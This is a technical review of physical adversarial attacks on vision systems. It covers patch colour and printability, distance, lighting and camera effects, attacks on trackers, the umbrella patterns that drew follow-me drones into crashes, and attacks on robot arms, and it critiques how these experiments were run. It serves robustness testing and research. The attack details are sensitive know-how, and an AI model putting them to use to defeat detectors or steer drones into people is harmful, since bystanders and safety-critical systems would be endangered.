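A printer replaces the colours it can't reproduce with the nearest ones it can make. Attack designers often try to avoid this with a *non-printability score*, which *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) gives as

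$$\mathcal{L}_{nps}=\sum_{p}\min_{c\in C}\lVert p-c\rVert^2$$

where $p$ is the colour of one pixel in the patch and $C$ is a list of printable colours. The score is zero if every pixel has a colour on the list, and rises as colours move away from it.

Biton and colleagues attribute part of the gap between their digital and camera results to colour, because 99.34% of pixels differed between the digital and printed patches. But when they photographed an unchanged scene every 30 seconds, 78.26% of pixels differed between consecutive photographs. Even the smallest change in a pixel's value counts as a difference, so these percentages are weak evidence of how much colour the printer lost.

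*Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch* (2023) describes a software test of colour error alone, in which random colour errors of up to 20% were added to finished patches. The success rate fell from 89.4% to 83.3% for an ordinary patch, and from 74.2% to 27.3% for a patch limited to a narrow range of dark colours. Real printing could lower success rates further, because random errors partly cancel out between neighbouring pixels, whereas a printer tends to shift every pixel of the same colour in the same direction.

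Limiting a patch to printable colours doesn't always weaken it. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) measured a printer's colours by printing and scanning a chart of 216 samples. They then optimised two kinds of patch for car roofs with identical settings, one limited to the measured colours and the other to an evenly spaced set of digital colours. In simulated tests, the printable colours made the attack more successful against three of six segmentation models, which label every pixel in an image, by up to 12 percentage points. They made it less successful against another segmentation model and two of four object detectors.

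None of these experiments measures how much of the gap between digital and physical results comes from ink alone. *DOEPatch* (2023) compares the distribution of hues in a patch before and after printing on a T-shirt, but this comparison doesn't show where in the patch the colours changed or how a detector reacts. *TRAP* (2026), which studies attacks on a model that controls robots, attributes the attack's loss of effect to printing, the camera and the lighting together.

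### Detail lost with distance

As a camera moves away, each of its pixels covers more of the patch and records the average colour of that area. Shrestha and colleagues express this as

$$\rho=\frac{Rg}{s}$$

where $R$ is the number of cells across the patch's pattern, $s$ is its width in metres, $g$ is the width of ground that one camera pixel covers, and $\rho$ is the number of cells across each camera pixel. With 256 cells across 2 metres and 5.6 cm of ground per pixel, $\rho$ is 7.17. Each pixel therefore averages about 51 cells, and a fine black-and-white chequerboard turns grey.

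Patches failed in a desert test by the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, and the main suspected cause was distance. The researchers fixed a patch 4 feet (1.2 metres) square to the roof of a Jeep, and a drone flying mostly at 400 feet (122 metres) followed the Jeep as it drove. The patch was meant to produce false detections on its own surface and hide nearby objects, but *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* reports that the researchers found no frame in which it worked as intended.

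In digital tests against a detector trained on drone images, the larger of two patches cut average precision from 0.71 to 0.02, while a random pattern of the same size had no effect. The team therefore checked several possible explanations for the physical failure. The printed patches still produced false detections in close-up phone photographs, so printing had not destroyed their effect. A digital patch also worked when pasted into the desert footage, so the background had not caused the failure. But in a phone photograph of the Jeep with several patches attached, the patches produced no false detections, so the team suspected scale and lighting.

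They thought scale was the more likely cause. The patch was 160 pixels wide in satellite images where each pixel covered 30 cm, so it represented a square 48 metres across, about 40 times as wide as the printed one. In a further digital test, shrinking either the patch or the background image to 89.5% of its size removed the effect. This shows that the attack was sensitive to resizing, but not that scale caused the failure in the desert, because resizing also blends neighbouring pixels and the loss of detail could have removed the effect. Glare, dust and trees also affected the footage.

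An experiment at the University of Adelaide, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, had more success with patches of similar size.

| | RAND test | Adelaide test |
|---|---|---|
| Camera height | Mostly 122 m | 40 m from a building, 60 m from a drone |
| Patch | 1.2 m square on a roof | 1.19 × 0.84 m on a roof, or 3.2 m strips around a car |
| Images used to design it | Mainly satellite and aircraft images, some from another drone project | Images of the same street and car park |
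| Simulated changes | None, except random resizing for one patch | Size, rotation, brightness, contrast and noise |
| Intended effect | False detections, and missed objects nearby | A lower score for the car |
| Result | No successful frame | Average objectness fell by 25% to 80% |

The Adelaide paper reports score reductions of up to 85%, but the lowest score ratio in its table, 0.197, is a reduction of 80%. The team filmed from closer range than RAND did and designed each patch at roughly its true size in the scene, which suggests that scale may have caused the RAND failure. But the designs, detectors and aims also differed, and RAND's one patch optimised with random resizing worked no better than its others. A fairer test would film the same printed patch and car from several heights.

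### Light and hue

Under a blue lamp, red ink looks almost black because the lamp gives it little red light to reflect. Software that changes the hue of a stored photograph turns the red into another bright colour. The patch may therefore look very different in the two pictures, even if their overall tint is similar.

The difference between camera and digital tests mattered in *Breaking the Illusion*, a study from Graz University of Technology. The researchers placed household objects and a printed patch in front of a camera, then changed the colour of an LED lamp. For comparison, they recoloured images digitally, using a small neural network to match the real lighting as closely as possible.

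YOLOv3's *mean average precision*, which is its average precision across every class of object, is lower when the patch is more effective. It was 0.14 with the digital colour change, where the patch worked, but 0.40 under the real lamp, where the patch failed.

In tests across the full range of lamp colours, the printed patch failed at hues between 200 and 300 degrees, roughly from blue to magenta. The digital patch was only slightly affected, at hues between 150 and 200 degrees. Because the objects, patch and camera stayed the same, this is good evidence that lighting caused the failure. It doesn't fully separate the effect of hue from that of brightness, since changing the lamp's colour changed both. The researchers suggest that the detector had seen few red or violet images in training, but they did not test this.

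They also varied brightness while keeping the camera's exposure time fixed. The printed patch stopped working when the image became overexposed, while the digital one worked equally well at every brightness setting. Once a sensor cell reaches its limit, it records the same value however much more light arrives, so different bright colours all become white. The measured light in the room never exceeded 61 lux, far less than in a normal office, but the exposure was long enough to overexpose the image. Testers should therefore check recorded frames for pixels at their maximum value before concluding that the patch is ineffective.

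Ordinary daylight had less effect in the Adelaide test. With a patch on the roof of a parked grey car, the objectness score ratio was 0.251 in sun and 0.255 in shade. For a white car, the ratios were 0.285 and 0.197, so the patch was somewhat more effective in shade.

### Viewing angle and surface shape

In *AngleRoCL*, Ji, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied how viewing angle affects whether a detector is fooled by pictures that an image generator made to look unlike a normal stop sign but still be detected as one. They tested 750 pictures digitally at one-degree steps across a half-circle, which gave 135,000 images. For most types of picture, the detector's confidence was highest from the front and fell towards the sides. A smaller physical test at fewer angles led to similar conclusions.

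The digital and physical tests at Graz also agreed. In both, the patch kept working when tilted by up to about 40 degrees but lost its effect when rotated more than 20 degrees in its own plane. Viewing angle can therefore defeat an attack without creating much of a gap between digital and physical results, because software can calculate how a flat surface looks from the side. The gap appears when a digital test shows the patch only from the front.

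Curved surfaces are harder to simulate than flat ones. If a patch 30 cm wide is wrapped around a body with a radius of 15 cm and its centre faces the camera, its left and right edges turn 57 degrees away and look about half as wide as they would on a flat board. Shadows also differ across the patch, and cloth may fold.

*Physical Adversarial Attacks vs The Sim-to-Real Gap*, from the US technology firm Two Six Technologies, describes two failed attempts to hide a person, one with small squares of coloured duct tape and the other with larger pieces of cardboard and face masks covered in tape. In the simulation, every piece faced the camera under even light, but on a real body the tape followed the body's contours and the cardboard would not stay facing forward. The company blames shape, orientation and shadows. That is plausible, but the trials were informal and all three factors changed together.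 A tester could isolate the effect of surface shape by mounting the same print on a flat board and then on a cylinder, under the same lamps.

### The camera's own processing

Different cameras produce different pixels from the same scene because their lenses, sensors and processing differ. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection* (2024), Wei, Wang and colleagues used two ordinary cameras and four phones to photograph a person holding several patches in turn. A second person stood in the scene without a patch as a control.

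The table shows attack success rates against YOLOv5, in per cent. AdvPatch and T-SEA are earlier attacks. The researchers designed the camera-aware patch using simulated camera processing. The digital column gives the lowest and highest rates across the original test images and four processed versions of them.

| Patch | Digital | Sony | Canon | iPhone | Redmi | Huawei | Samsung |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
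| Random noise | 7.3–14.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AdvPatch | 19.7–38.3 | 20 | 35 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| T-SEA | 44.5–53.0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Camera-aware patch | 54.4–73.8 | 95 | 95 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 95 |

AdvPatch succeeded in 35% of the Canon photographs but in none of the iPhone photographs. Each result comes from only 20 photographs, five from each of four sessions, so the exact rates are uncertain. The experiment shows that the choice of camera can matter, but it doesn't isolate the processor's effect, because the lens and sensor changed too.

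The digital test isolates the effect of camera processing, and its results don't support Wei and colleagues' claim that this processing inherently weakens attacks. Across the nine patches in their digital table, including random noise, the success rate was higher with simulated processing than without it in 35 of 36 comparisons. Part of this rise probably occurred because processing made people slightly harder to detect, since the rate for random noise rose as well.

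A change in the scoring rule also explains some of T-SEA's drop from about 50% to almost zero. As described earlier, T-SEA often made the detector draw several boxes on parts of a person, which might not count as correct detections in the digital test. For the photographs, the researchers counted the attack as a failure if any box covered even half the body.

### Motion blur

In the earlier example of a stop sign passing sideways, motion blur smears the sign by a fifth of its width, enough to erase much of a patch's detail. None of these studies isolates this effect with a real moving target.

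The Graz team came closest to isolating the effect of blur, but they did it by smoothing images in software. The patch had no effect on the detector when the smoothing was heavy, and it began to work once enough detail remained. Smoothing blurs an image in every direction, while motion blurs it mainly along one line.

The Adelaide team compared moving cars with parked ones. With a roof patch on the grey car, the score ratio was 0.343 when the car moved and about 0.25 when it was parked. For the white car, the ratio was 0.286 when it moved, 0.285 when it was parked in sun and 0.197 when it was parked in shade. A higher ratio means a weaker attack, so the patches worked about as well or somewhat less well on moving cars. However, the moving cars passed through both sun and shade, and the team did not measure blur.

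Motion blur may have been negligible. A car moving at 5 m/s travels 1 cm during a 2-millisecond exposure, which is less than a fifth of a pixel at 5.6 cm of ground per pixel. Changes in light, background and viewing angle could easily matter more.

A motorised track could show how motion affects a particular patch. The tester would photograph the patched target and then a clean one from the same positions, both stationary and at several speeds, keeping the exposure and lighting fixed.

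### What changed when the patch was trained through a real camera?

Biton and colleagues put the real camera inside the optimisation process instead of correcting each cause separately. A projector displayed a patch on an object, a camera photographed the scene, and a detector scored the photograph. A program then adjusted the patch, and the cycle repeated. The photographs already included the effects of the room's light, the object's surface and the camera's processing, so no one had to model them.

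The table compares the results for a potted plant. Each value is the average confidence over ten runs.

| Detector | No patch | Digital | Digitally trained, printed | Camera-trained, projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| RetinaNet | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.34 |
| SSD | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.38 |

The projected patches worked better than the printed and digital ones. In a test with another attack, the projected patch reduced YOLOv3's confidence in a stop sign from about 1 to 0, while a printed, digitally trained patch left it at 1. Outdoors, projected patches reduced YOLOv4's confidence from 0.95 to 0 for a parked car and from 0.95 to 0.39 for a stop sign.

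The training method may not account for the whole improvement, because the medium changed too. A powerful projector adds light to an object, while ink only absorbs some of the light already there. The projected patches altered the photographs more than the digital ones did, and the printed patches altered them least. To separate the two explanations, the researchers could have projected the digitally trained patches. Projecting a plain white square would also have shown how much of the effect came from bright light alone.

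The test also used the same conditions as the training, so it doesn't show whether a projected patch would still work if the camera or position changed. The method works only on stationary objects with a suitable surface. On cups of six colours, it reduced the detector's confidence to zero for the white, light grey and yellow cups, but by less than half for the blue and orange ones.

Distance had the clearest effect. The patch reduced the detector's confidence in a model car by a median of under 1% at half a metre, 16% at one metre and 77% at 1.5 metres. Beyond 1.5 metres, the detector failed to find the car even without a patch, so the attack was most effective near the limit of detection, where a small disturbance may be enough to prevent detection.

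### Do physical tests ever match or exceed digital ones?

The camera-aware patch did better in photographs than in the digital test on all six cameras. Part of the difference may again come from the scoring. The digital test counted detections with confidence as low as 0.001, whereas the researchers describe a person in the photographs as hidden once the score falls below 0.25, which is much easier to achieve.

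In the Adelaide street test, printed roof patches worked about as well as digital ones, lowering scores by 66% to 80%, compared with an average of 71% digitally. In the car park, scores fell by 88% digitally but by 25% to 79% on real cars. Strips placed around a car did best in the digital street test, lowering scores by 81%, but lowered them by only 25% and 57% physically.

The team did not test random patterns physically. When added digitally, random patterns lowered scores by 29% on the street and 51% in the car park. The smallest physical drop from a roof patch, 25% in the car park, may therefore have come simply from covering part of the roof, though this explanation fits the street results less well.

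The apparently more recent figures from Woo and Lee should not count as independent confirmation of the Adelaide findings, because they include the same patch sizes and exactly the same range of physical score ratios for roof patches as the Adelaide team's 2021 street test.

Other recent papers also report attacks that work in the physical world, as Cao and colleagues did in their pedestrian test. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that its patches remained effective after printing and in real scenes. It illustrates this with example photographs, which can show that an attack is possible but not how often it works.

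Evidence on newer detectors is still mostly digital. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports that patches designed against YOLOv8 cut its mean average precision to 7.42% on one set of images and 2.78% on another, and includes a physical demonstration. Biton and colleagues tested their projected patches on YOLOv11, which they had not used to design them. The patches reduced its confidence scores for a potted plant and a cup to zero, although a digital patch did the same for the cup.

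Causes can also be hard to separate in small physical trials. In *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026), a printed patch made YOLOv5 label a bottle as a chair from 40 cm away. On two other bottles, 54 cm away, the detector gave the right labels, with confidences of 0.41 and 0.81, but misplaced the boxes. The weaker effect could have come from the new bottles or the greater distance. Testing the original bottle at 54 cm would have helped separate these two explanations.

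### Why a failed patch doesn't prove that a system is robust

A successful attack shows that a system has a weakness under some conditions, but a failed attack shows only that one patch didn't work under the conditions tested. AdvPatch, for example, failed in all 20 iPhone photographs, but the camera-aware patch succeeded in all 20 with the same phone and detector. Anyone who had tested only AdvPatch could have wrongly concluded that this combination was safe.

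The RAND team tested one type of attack and made little use of expectation over transformation. They acknowledge that other attacks might work, but still conclude that adversarial attacks do not seem to pose an immediate threat to safety-critical systems. Their results support only the conclusion that these patches were ineffective when viewed from above in the desert. Their checks are still worth copying. When a patch fails, a tester can paste it digitally into clean footage from the same rig and photograph the print close up. If it fails there too, the patch itself may be at fault.

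The number of tests also matters. Shrestha and colleagues detected no effect from their printed decals, but could conclude only that the true success rate was probably no higher than 13.3%. This did not contradict their simulation, which had predicted 12.1%. Even 21 independent tests with no successful attacks would leave a 95% upper limit of about 13.3% on the success rate, by the previous section's formula for runs without a failure.

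As a defence, Wei and colleagues retrained YOLOv5 on images containing their camera-aware patch. The patch's success rate in photographs fell from 95.8% to zero, and two related patches succeeded in at most 4% of photographs. To find out whether the retrained detector is robust more generally, testers would have to design new patches against it and photograph them.

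## What changes when the system follows the target or acts on what it sees?

A detector processes each frame separately, so testers can count its errors frame by frame. A tracker combines results from many frames. A drone or robot arm also moves in response to those results, which changes the next frame.

### How a tracker handles missed frames

Wang, Man and colleagues, in *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory*, describe how most trackers in cars and surveillance systems match a detector's boxes from one frame to the next. For each object, the tracker stores the position, size and shape of its box, and how fast the position and size are changing. When a new frame arrives, it predicts where the box should be, assuming steady motion. For the horizontal position $u$ and a speed of $\dot u$ pixels per frame, the prediction is

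$$\hat u_t = u_{t-1} + \dot u_{t-1}.$$

The tracker then measures how well each predicted box overlaps each detected one, usually by intersection over union, and chooses the set of pairs with the best total match. Some trackers also compare the objects' appearance. Finally, the tracker moves its estimate part of the way from the prediction to the detected position $z_t$:

$$u_t = \hat u_t + K(z_t - \hat u_t).$$

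The weight $K$ lies between 0 and 1. A standard method called a *Kalman filter* calculates it from the uncertainties of the prediction and the detection.

If no detection matches, the tracker keeps the predicted position and continues at the same speed until it reaches its limit of consecutive misses.

The roadside sign in the scaling example was 37.5 pixels wide and moved 25 pixels between frames. Without motion prediction, the intersection over union between its old box and the next detection would be only 0.2. If the tracker predicts the motion but has the speed wrong by 10%, and the detector misses four frames, the predicted box is 12.5 pixels off by the fifth frame. The intersection over union is then still 0.5, so a tracker that requires at least 0.3 would match the sign again.

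The invented patches A, B and C all caused the same number of misses, but a patch can also succeed with fewer misses than one that fails. If the tracker again drops the sign after five consecutive misses, a patch that hides the sign in every sixth of 60 frames causes ten misses without making the tracker drop it. A patch that hides the sign in only five consecutive frames does make the tracker drop it.

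*ControlLoc*, by Ma, Wang and colleagues, and a paper by Wang and colleagues both cite an earlier finding that an attack on the detector alone affects tracking only if it succeeds in at least 98% of 60 consecutive frames. Both papers describe that success rate as beyond existing attacks. But the threshold depends on the tracker, and five frames are enough for the tracker in the example. Cao and colleagues' patch also hid a pedestrian for 69 frames in a row, although only from one detector and with the car moving at walking pace.

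### Misplaced boxes

Shifting a bounding box can have a longer effect than removing it. If the detector places a parked car slightly too far to the left for a few frames, the tracker calculates a sideways speed that the car doesn't have. The predicted box keeps drifting after the detector recovers and may no longer overlap the correct detections. If so, the tracker keeps the false track until it reaches its limit of consecutive misses.

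Ma and colleagues produced this kind of error with a monitor on the back of a car. The monitor played an ordinary advertisement, with an altered picture in only four or five frames. The attack succeeded in about 98% of digital tests on two sets of driving video and in 79% of tests with a real vehicle. An earlier attack of the same kind never succeeded in the real-vehicle tests.

The physical result covers the camera, detector and tracker, but not the car's reaction. To measure that, the team connected a complete driving system, Baidu Apollo, to a simulator. The simulated car crashed in 72.5% of runs designed to make it overlook an obstacle, and braked needlessly in 96.3% of runs designed to place a false obstacle in its path.

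AttrackZone uses a projector to shift the box of a *single-object tracker*, which searches each new frame for the area that best matches a picture of one chosen target. Muller, Man and colleagues (2023), in *Demo: Physically Hijacking Object Trackers*, report that it succeeded 92% of the time on average and needed 0.3 to 3 seconds of continuous projection (9 to 90 frames at 30 frames per second).

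The 92% success rate averages results from three kinds of test: attacks added digitally to standard test videos, attacks on computer-generated driving scenes, and trials with a real camera, projector and vehicles in a controlled setting. The paper, a one-page summary, gives no separate rate for the real trials. It says the time required differs between digital and physical tests but gives no figure for either. The difference could be important, since a car at 15 m/s covers 4.5 metres in 0.3 seconds and 45 metres in 3 seconds. Wang and colleagues add that the projector needs dark surroundings, so even a high success rate in the real trials would not apply to daylight.

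### When the movement is the attack

In Wang and colleagues' AdvTraj attack, a person or vehicle moves in a way that makes the tracker transfer the attacker's identity number to someone else nearby. The attack needs no patch or projector. A surveillance system might then follow the wrong person, or a car might predict a pedestrian's path from another pedestrian's past movements.

The attack exploits the tracker's assumption of steady motion. If a walker suddenly changes speed beside someone else, the box predicted for the walker may fit the other person better. In this study, the attack succeeds only if the other person receives the walker's old tracking number and the walker gets a different one, whereas many earlier studies counted any change of number as a success.

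In the driving simulator CARLA, the attack succeeded in 100% of tests against SORT, a simple tracker whose workings the attacker knew, and in up to 93% against five other trackers. In the real world, the highest success rate was 45%. These figures are not directly comparable because the simulated attackers followed a computer-optimised path. That path would have required precise motor control, so the real-world tests used two simpler manoeuvres that a person could perform. The lower success rate could be due to the simpler path, human error in following it, or the use of real cameras and detectors.

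A rig with two motorised carriages, each holding a life-size figure, could separate these causes. One carriage would repeat the target's walk exactly while the other followed the optimised path, then the simpler one. Timing is critical. A person 50 cm wide who walks across the view at 1.4 m/s, 10 metres from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, spans 50 pixels and moves 14 pixels in a tenth of a second. Changing speed a tenth of a second late would shift the box by more than a quarter of its width.

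The carriages would also need more acceleration than most camera tests require. A person can stop from walking pace within about a step, but a carriage that brakes at 1 m/s² needs 1.4 seconds and almost a metre to stop. For the baseline, the two figures on the carriages should pass each other at constant speed, because trackers sometimes swap identities when people cross, even without an attack.

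### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an *open-loop test*, the camera and target follow a preset path regardless of the vision system's output. This is enough to test a tracker in a fixed surveillance camera, because the tracker's output doesn't steer anything. In a *closed-loop test*, the vision system's output changes how the camera or target moves, which changes the next image. Position feedback inside the rig doesn't make a test closed-loop, since it only keeps the carriage on its planned path.

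When a system acts on an error, the action may reduce the error or make it worse. A robot that turns away from its task because of a patch may lose sight of the patch and recover. A drone that flies towards a patch sees it in more detail, which may strengthen the effect. A test with a preset path can't show which will happen, because the camera doesn't go where the error would have led it.

Drones that film people provide a simple example. Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025), in *FlyTrap*, explain that many of them keep their distance by keeping the person's box the same size. If the box shrinks, the drone flies forward. A person of height $H$ at distance $Z$ should have a box $fH/Z$ pixels high. Suppose that a pattern makes the tracker draw the box at only a fraction $r$ of that height. The drone, which started at distance $Z_0$, then flies forward until the box returns to its original size:

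$$\frac{r f H}{Z} = \frac{fH}{Z_0}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad Z = rZ_0.$$

If $r$ stays at 0.5, a drone that starts 12 metres away stops at 6. But $r$ can change with distance, as in this invented example. The drone keeps approaching as long as $r$ is below the value in the second column.

| Distance | Value of $r$ at which the drone stops | Pattern P | Pattern Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
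| 9 m | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 6 m | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 3 m | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 1 m | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

The drone stops 3.6 metres from pattern P but never stops for Q. P would still look like the stronger attack in a frame-by-frame test, because it shrinks the box more on average (a mean $r$ of 0.30, against 0.37 for Q). A tester with a rail could measure $r$ at each distance in an open-loop run and estimate the stopping point from a table like this one. The estimate would ignore the drone's speed and reaction time and assume that $r$ depends only on distance.

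### Drones that follow people

In research for the NDSS 2026 security conference, Xie and colleagues tested whether patterns printed on umbrellas could draw such drones closer. They began with open-loop tests, using a phone to record ten-second videos of each umbrella at several distances, then running two trackers on the videos. With the basic umbrellas, the box shrank by about the same amount at every distance between 2 and 8 metres, like pattern P. With a second type, which they call progressive, it shrank more as the camera came closer, like pattern Q.

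For the closed-loop tests, the researchers built a drone with a tracker whose workings they knew. An operator carried the drone instead of flying it, both for safety and to make distances easier to measure. Starting from seven distances between 6 and 12 metres, the operator walked towards the umbrella until the tracker's box returned to its original size. The researchers measured success by the final distance, using limits of 9 metres, the range of a net gun; 6 metres, the range of a known attack on drone cameras; and 0.5 metres, close enough to hit the drone.

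The table compares the results with an earlier digital score. That score is the percentage of video frames in which the attack succeeded, averaged over a range of thresholds for box size and tracker confidence. The last three columns give the percentage of carried runs that ended within each distance.

| Tracker and umbrella | Digital score per frame | 9 m | 6 m | 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixFormer, basic | 42.0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
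| MixFormer, progressive | 78.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| SiamRPN-ResNet, basic | 44.3 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| SiamRPN-ResNet, progressive | 50.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| SiamRPN-AlexNet, basic | 17.0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| SiamRPN-MobileNet, basic | 32.1 | 100 | 85.7 | 0 |

For SiamRPN-ResNet, the two umbrellas' digital scores differ by only 6.5 points, but one umbrella always brought the drone within half a metre and the other never did. The umbrella with the lowest score, 17.0, still brought the drone within 6 metres every time.

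The 9-metre column is less impressive than it looks. If the seven starting distances were a metre apart, four of them were within 9 metres, and those runs would have counted as successes without any attack. The 6-metre column has the same problem for one run. Reporting the final distance as a fraction of the starting distance would have avoided this. The 0.5-metre results don't have this problem, because every run began at least 6 metres away.

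Neither the carried runs nor the later flights include results for an ordinary umbrella, which also covers part of the person and might shrink the box. In the digital test, an umbrella printed with a photograph of the person averaged 36.0 across the four trackers, slightly higher than the basic patterns at 33.9, so controls could have mattered in the physical tests.

Xie and colleagues then flew three commercial drones, ten times each. They measured each drone's horizontal distance by following it on foot past markers on the ground, and combined this with its altitude. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started 12 metres away. It came within 9 metres in six flights and within 6 metres in three, but never crashed. The DJI Neo and HoverAir X1, which follow people from about 2 metres, crashed in six and eight flights respectively. Only one of the umbrellas, a basic one designed against MixFormer, worked on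 all three drones. The researchers reported the weakness to the manufacturers before publishing.

With ten flights each, the difference between six crashes and eight could easily be chance. The difference between the Mini and the two smaller drones is clearer. The team suspects that the smaller drones lack software that checks the tracking, but the difference in starting distance may be a simpler explanation. By the formula above, a drone that starts at 2 metres reaches half a metre if $r$ is 0.25, whereas one that starts at 12 metres needs an $r$ of about 0.04. The same umbrella could crash one and not the other even if both ran identical software. Flying the drones from the same distance, if their settings allow it, would test this.

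### Delay, speed and safety stops

A person carrying a drone can stop as soon as the box reaches the right size, but a flying drone can't. In one flight, the Mini's controller showed it moving forward at 5 m/s while descending at 2.5 m/s, a combined speed of 5.6 m/s. If the drone responds to each image 0.2 seconds late, it travels 1.1 metres before it starts to brake, and braking at 5 m/s² takes another 3.1 metres, for a total of 4.2 metres. With pattern P, a drone that began to respond only 3.6 metres away would therefore hit the person.

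A drone that slows down as it approaches does better, but the attack interferes with this too. Suppose that the drone sets its approach speed in proportion to how far it appears to be beyond its intended distance $Z_0$. The shrunken box makes the distance appear to be $Z/r$, so the approach speed is

$$k\left(\frac{Z}{r}-Z_0\right)=\frac{k}{r}\,(Z-rZ_0),$$

where $k$ sets how strongly the drone reacts. The attack moves the stopping point to $rZ_0$ and also multiplies the strength of the reaction by $1/r$. With $r$ at 0.3, a drone 6 metres from the person behaves as though it were 20 metres away. It is still flying fast with only 2.4 metres left before its stopping point. The stronger reaction also leaves less room for delay before the drone overshoots.

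A rail could test this without the danger of flight. A computer would convert each box into a speed command, and the motion controller would drive the carriage at that speed, up to a safe limit. The tester could add delay by holding each command back for a set time. If the rail runs at a sixth of the correct speed, the delay, the exposure and the tracker's memory must all be six times as long.

The outcome should include the smallest distance as well as the final one. If a drone overshoots to 30 cm from a person and then backs away to 3.6 metres, the final distance alone doesn't show the near miss. The drone's speed at the closest point and the time it took to get there are also worth recording.

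Safety stops make results harder to count. A drone's own obstacle avoidance is part of the system being tested, so it should stay on in at least some runs. The rig's emergency stop is separate from that system, so if it halts the carriage half a metre from the target, the tester knows only that the carriage got that close and should record half a metre as a limit, not as the final distance.

After a closed-loop attack run, the rail can replay the same path with a clean target. If the tracker fails at the same point in the replay, the camera's position may explain the failure. If it works normally, the adversarial pattern is the more likely cause.

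### Robot arms

Many robot arms carry a camera on the wrist, so every movement changes the view. In *Beyond the Patch* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), a neural network converted wrist-camera images directly into movements to reach a can of soup. The researchers placed another object nearby with a printed texture meant to attract the arm.

The simulations measured both the error in the arm's individual movements and the outcome of the whole task. The table shows the results by the arm's starting distance from the adversarial object. Each distance range covers 500 runs, all from starting positions where the arm could reach the can when there was no attack.

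| Starting distance | Average position error per movement (paper's units) | Runs that ended at the adversarial object |
|---|---|---|
| 25–36 cm | 0.53 | 61.6% |
| 36–47 cm | 0.51 | 76.6% |
| 47–58 cm | 0.45 | 82.2% |
| 58–69 cm | 0.40 | 84.2% |
| 69–80 cm | 0.35 | 97.4% |

The attack succeeded most often where it caused the smallest errors in individual movements, possibly because small errors in the same direction have more time to add up over a longer journey. Arms that started close to the adversarial object may also have been closer to the can.

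Lee and colleagues also tried an attack that pushed the arm away from its correct movements without drawing it towards the object. This attack made the arm miss the can in only 15% of runs, compared with 82% for the main attack. The arm often turned until the object left the camera's view, and then recovered. A test with a preset camera path would have kept the object in view and would not have shown the recovery.

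The team ran the physical tests on a Fetch robot with a wrist camera, using two shapes of adversarial object. The goal was the can of soup in scene A and a cube in scene B. Each pairing of scene and shape had 30 trials, covering five starting positions of the arm and six positions of the object. A trial counted if the gripper came within 10 cm of the adversarial object and was closer to it than to anything else.

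| Scene and adversarial object | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| A, cube | 71.6% | 60.0% |
| A, cylinder | 76.2% | 73.3% |
| B, cube | 72.8% | 50.0% |
| B, cylinder | 75.4% | 53.3% |

The researchers describe the loss as slight, which is fair for scene A, where the real rate was about 7 points lower on average. With 60 trials, that difference could be due to chance. In scene B, the average drop was 22 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers attribute the loss to lighting, shadows and print quality, but didn't test these separately.

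In the reported real trials, the robot failed to reach its goal 60% to 77% of the time. This is weak evidence of the attack's effect, because a real robot can fail without an attack and the results include no real trials with a plain object. The share of trials in which the robot went to the adversarial object is stronger evidence, since an arm that fails for other reasons is not especially likely to end up there.

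When the object moved during the task, the attack attracted the real arm in 46.7% of trials in scene A and 40.0% in scene B. Both rates were lower than those for either stationary object in the same scene. The paper doesn't report the object's speed or path, so other laboratories can't repeat the movement exactly or tell whether faster movement would weaken the attack further. A small linear stage under the object would solve this problem, and a plain object on the same stage would show how much the movement alone disturbs the robot.

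An attack may also leave the arm in a position from which it can't complete the task, even if the pattern then disappears. *Beyond Patch Removal* (2026) tests this in simulation by removing the patch partway through a run and letting the robot continue from its current position with clean images. It compares the robot's recovery with its recovery from a random patch of the same size in the same place. A physical version could use a screen that switches to a plain image when the arm or carriage reaches a chosen position.

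The mechanics of a real arm might reduce the effect of an attack. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studies models that turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. It suggests that smoothing of the arm's path and spare freedom in its joints can partly compensate for bad decisions. For example, if an arm moves to the average of its last ten commanded positions, one command that is 5 cm off causes an error of only half a centimetre, but ten such commands in a row move it the full 5 cm. Smoothing would reduce scattered errors and let sustained ones through, much as a tracker does with missed detections.

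They offer smoothing as one reason why attacks were weaker in what they call the physical setting, but their experiments don't show that it helps. With one model, the robot completed 98% of tasks without an attack, 6% with a patch designed on simulated data and 40% with a patch designed on recordings of real robots. All three figures come from a simulator, so the mechanics of a real arm can't explain the difference between the two patches. In a small trial on a real robot, with three attempts at each of three tasks, the patch caused every attempt to fail. To test the explanation, an experimenter could record the commands from an attacked run and send them to the same arm twice, once with smoothing and once without.

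## Can simulation replace physical rigs?

Several of the results above came from simulators, including the crash rates for Baidu Apollo and the effect of a robot arm's starting distance. Some researchers think simulation should also be the standard way to compare attacks.

### The case for simulation

*PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) argues for simulation on the grounds that physical tests are slow, expensive and hard to control. When researchers photograph two attacks in turn, the camera angle and the shadows usually differ. A simulator can put the camera and the Sun in exactly the same places each time and change only the pattern on the target. *Exploring the Physical World Adversarial Robustness of Vehicle Detection* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adds that testing a painted car on a road means closing the road, altering the car and then trying to recreate the same conditions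 for the next attack.

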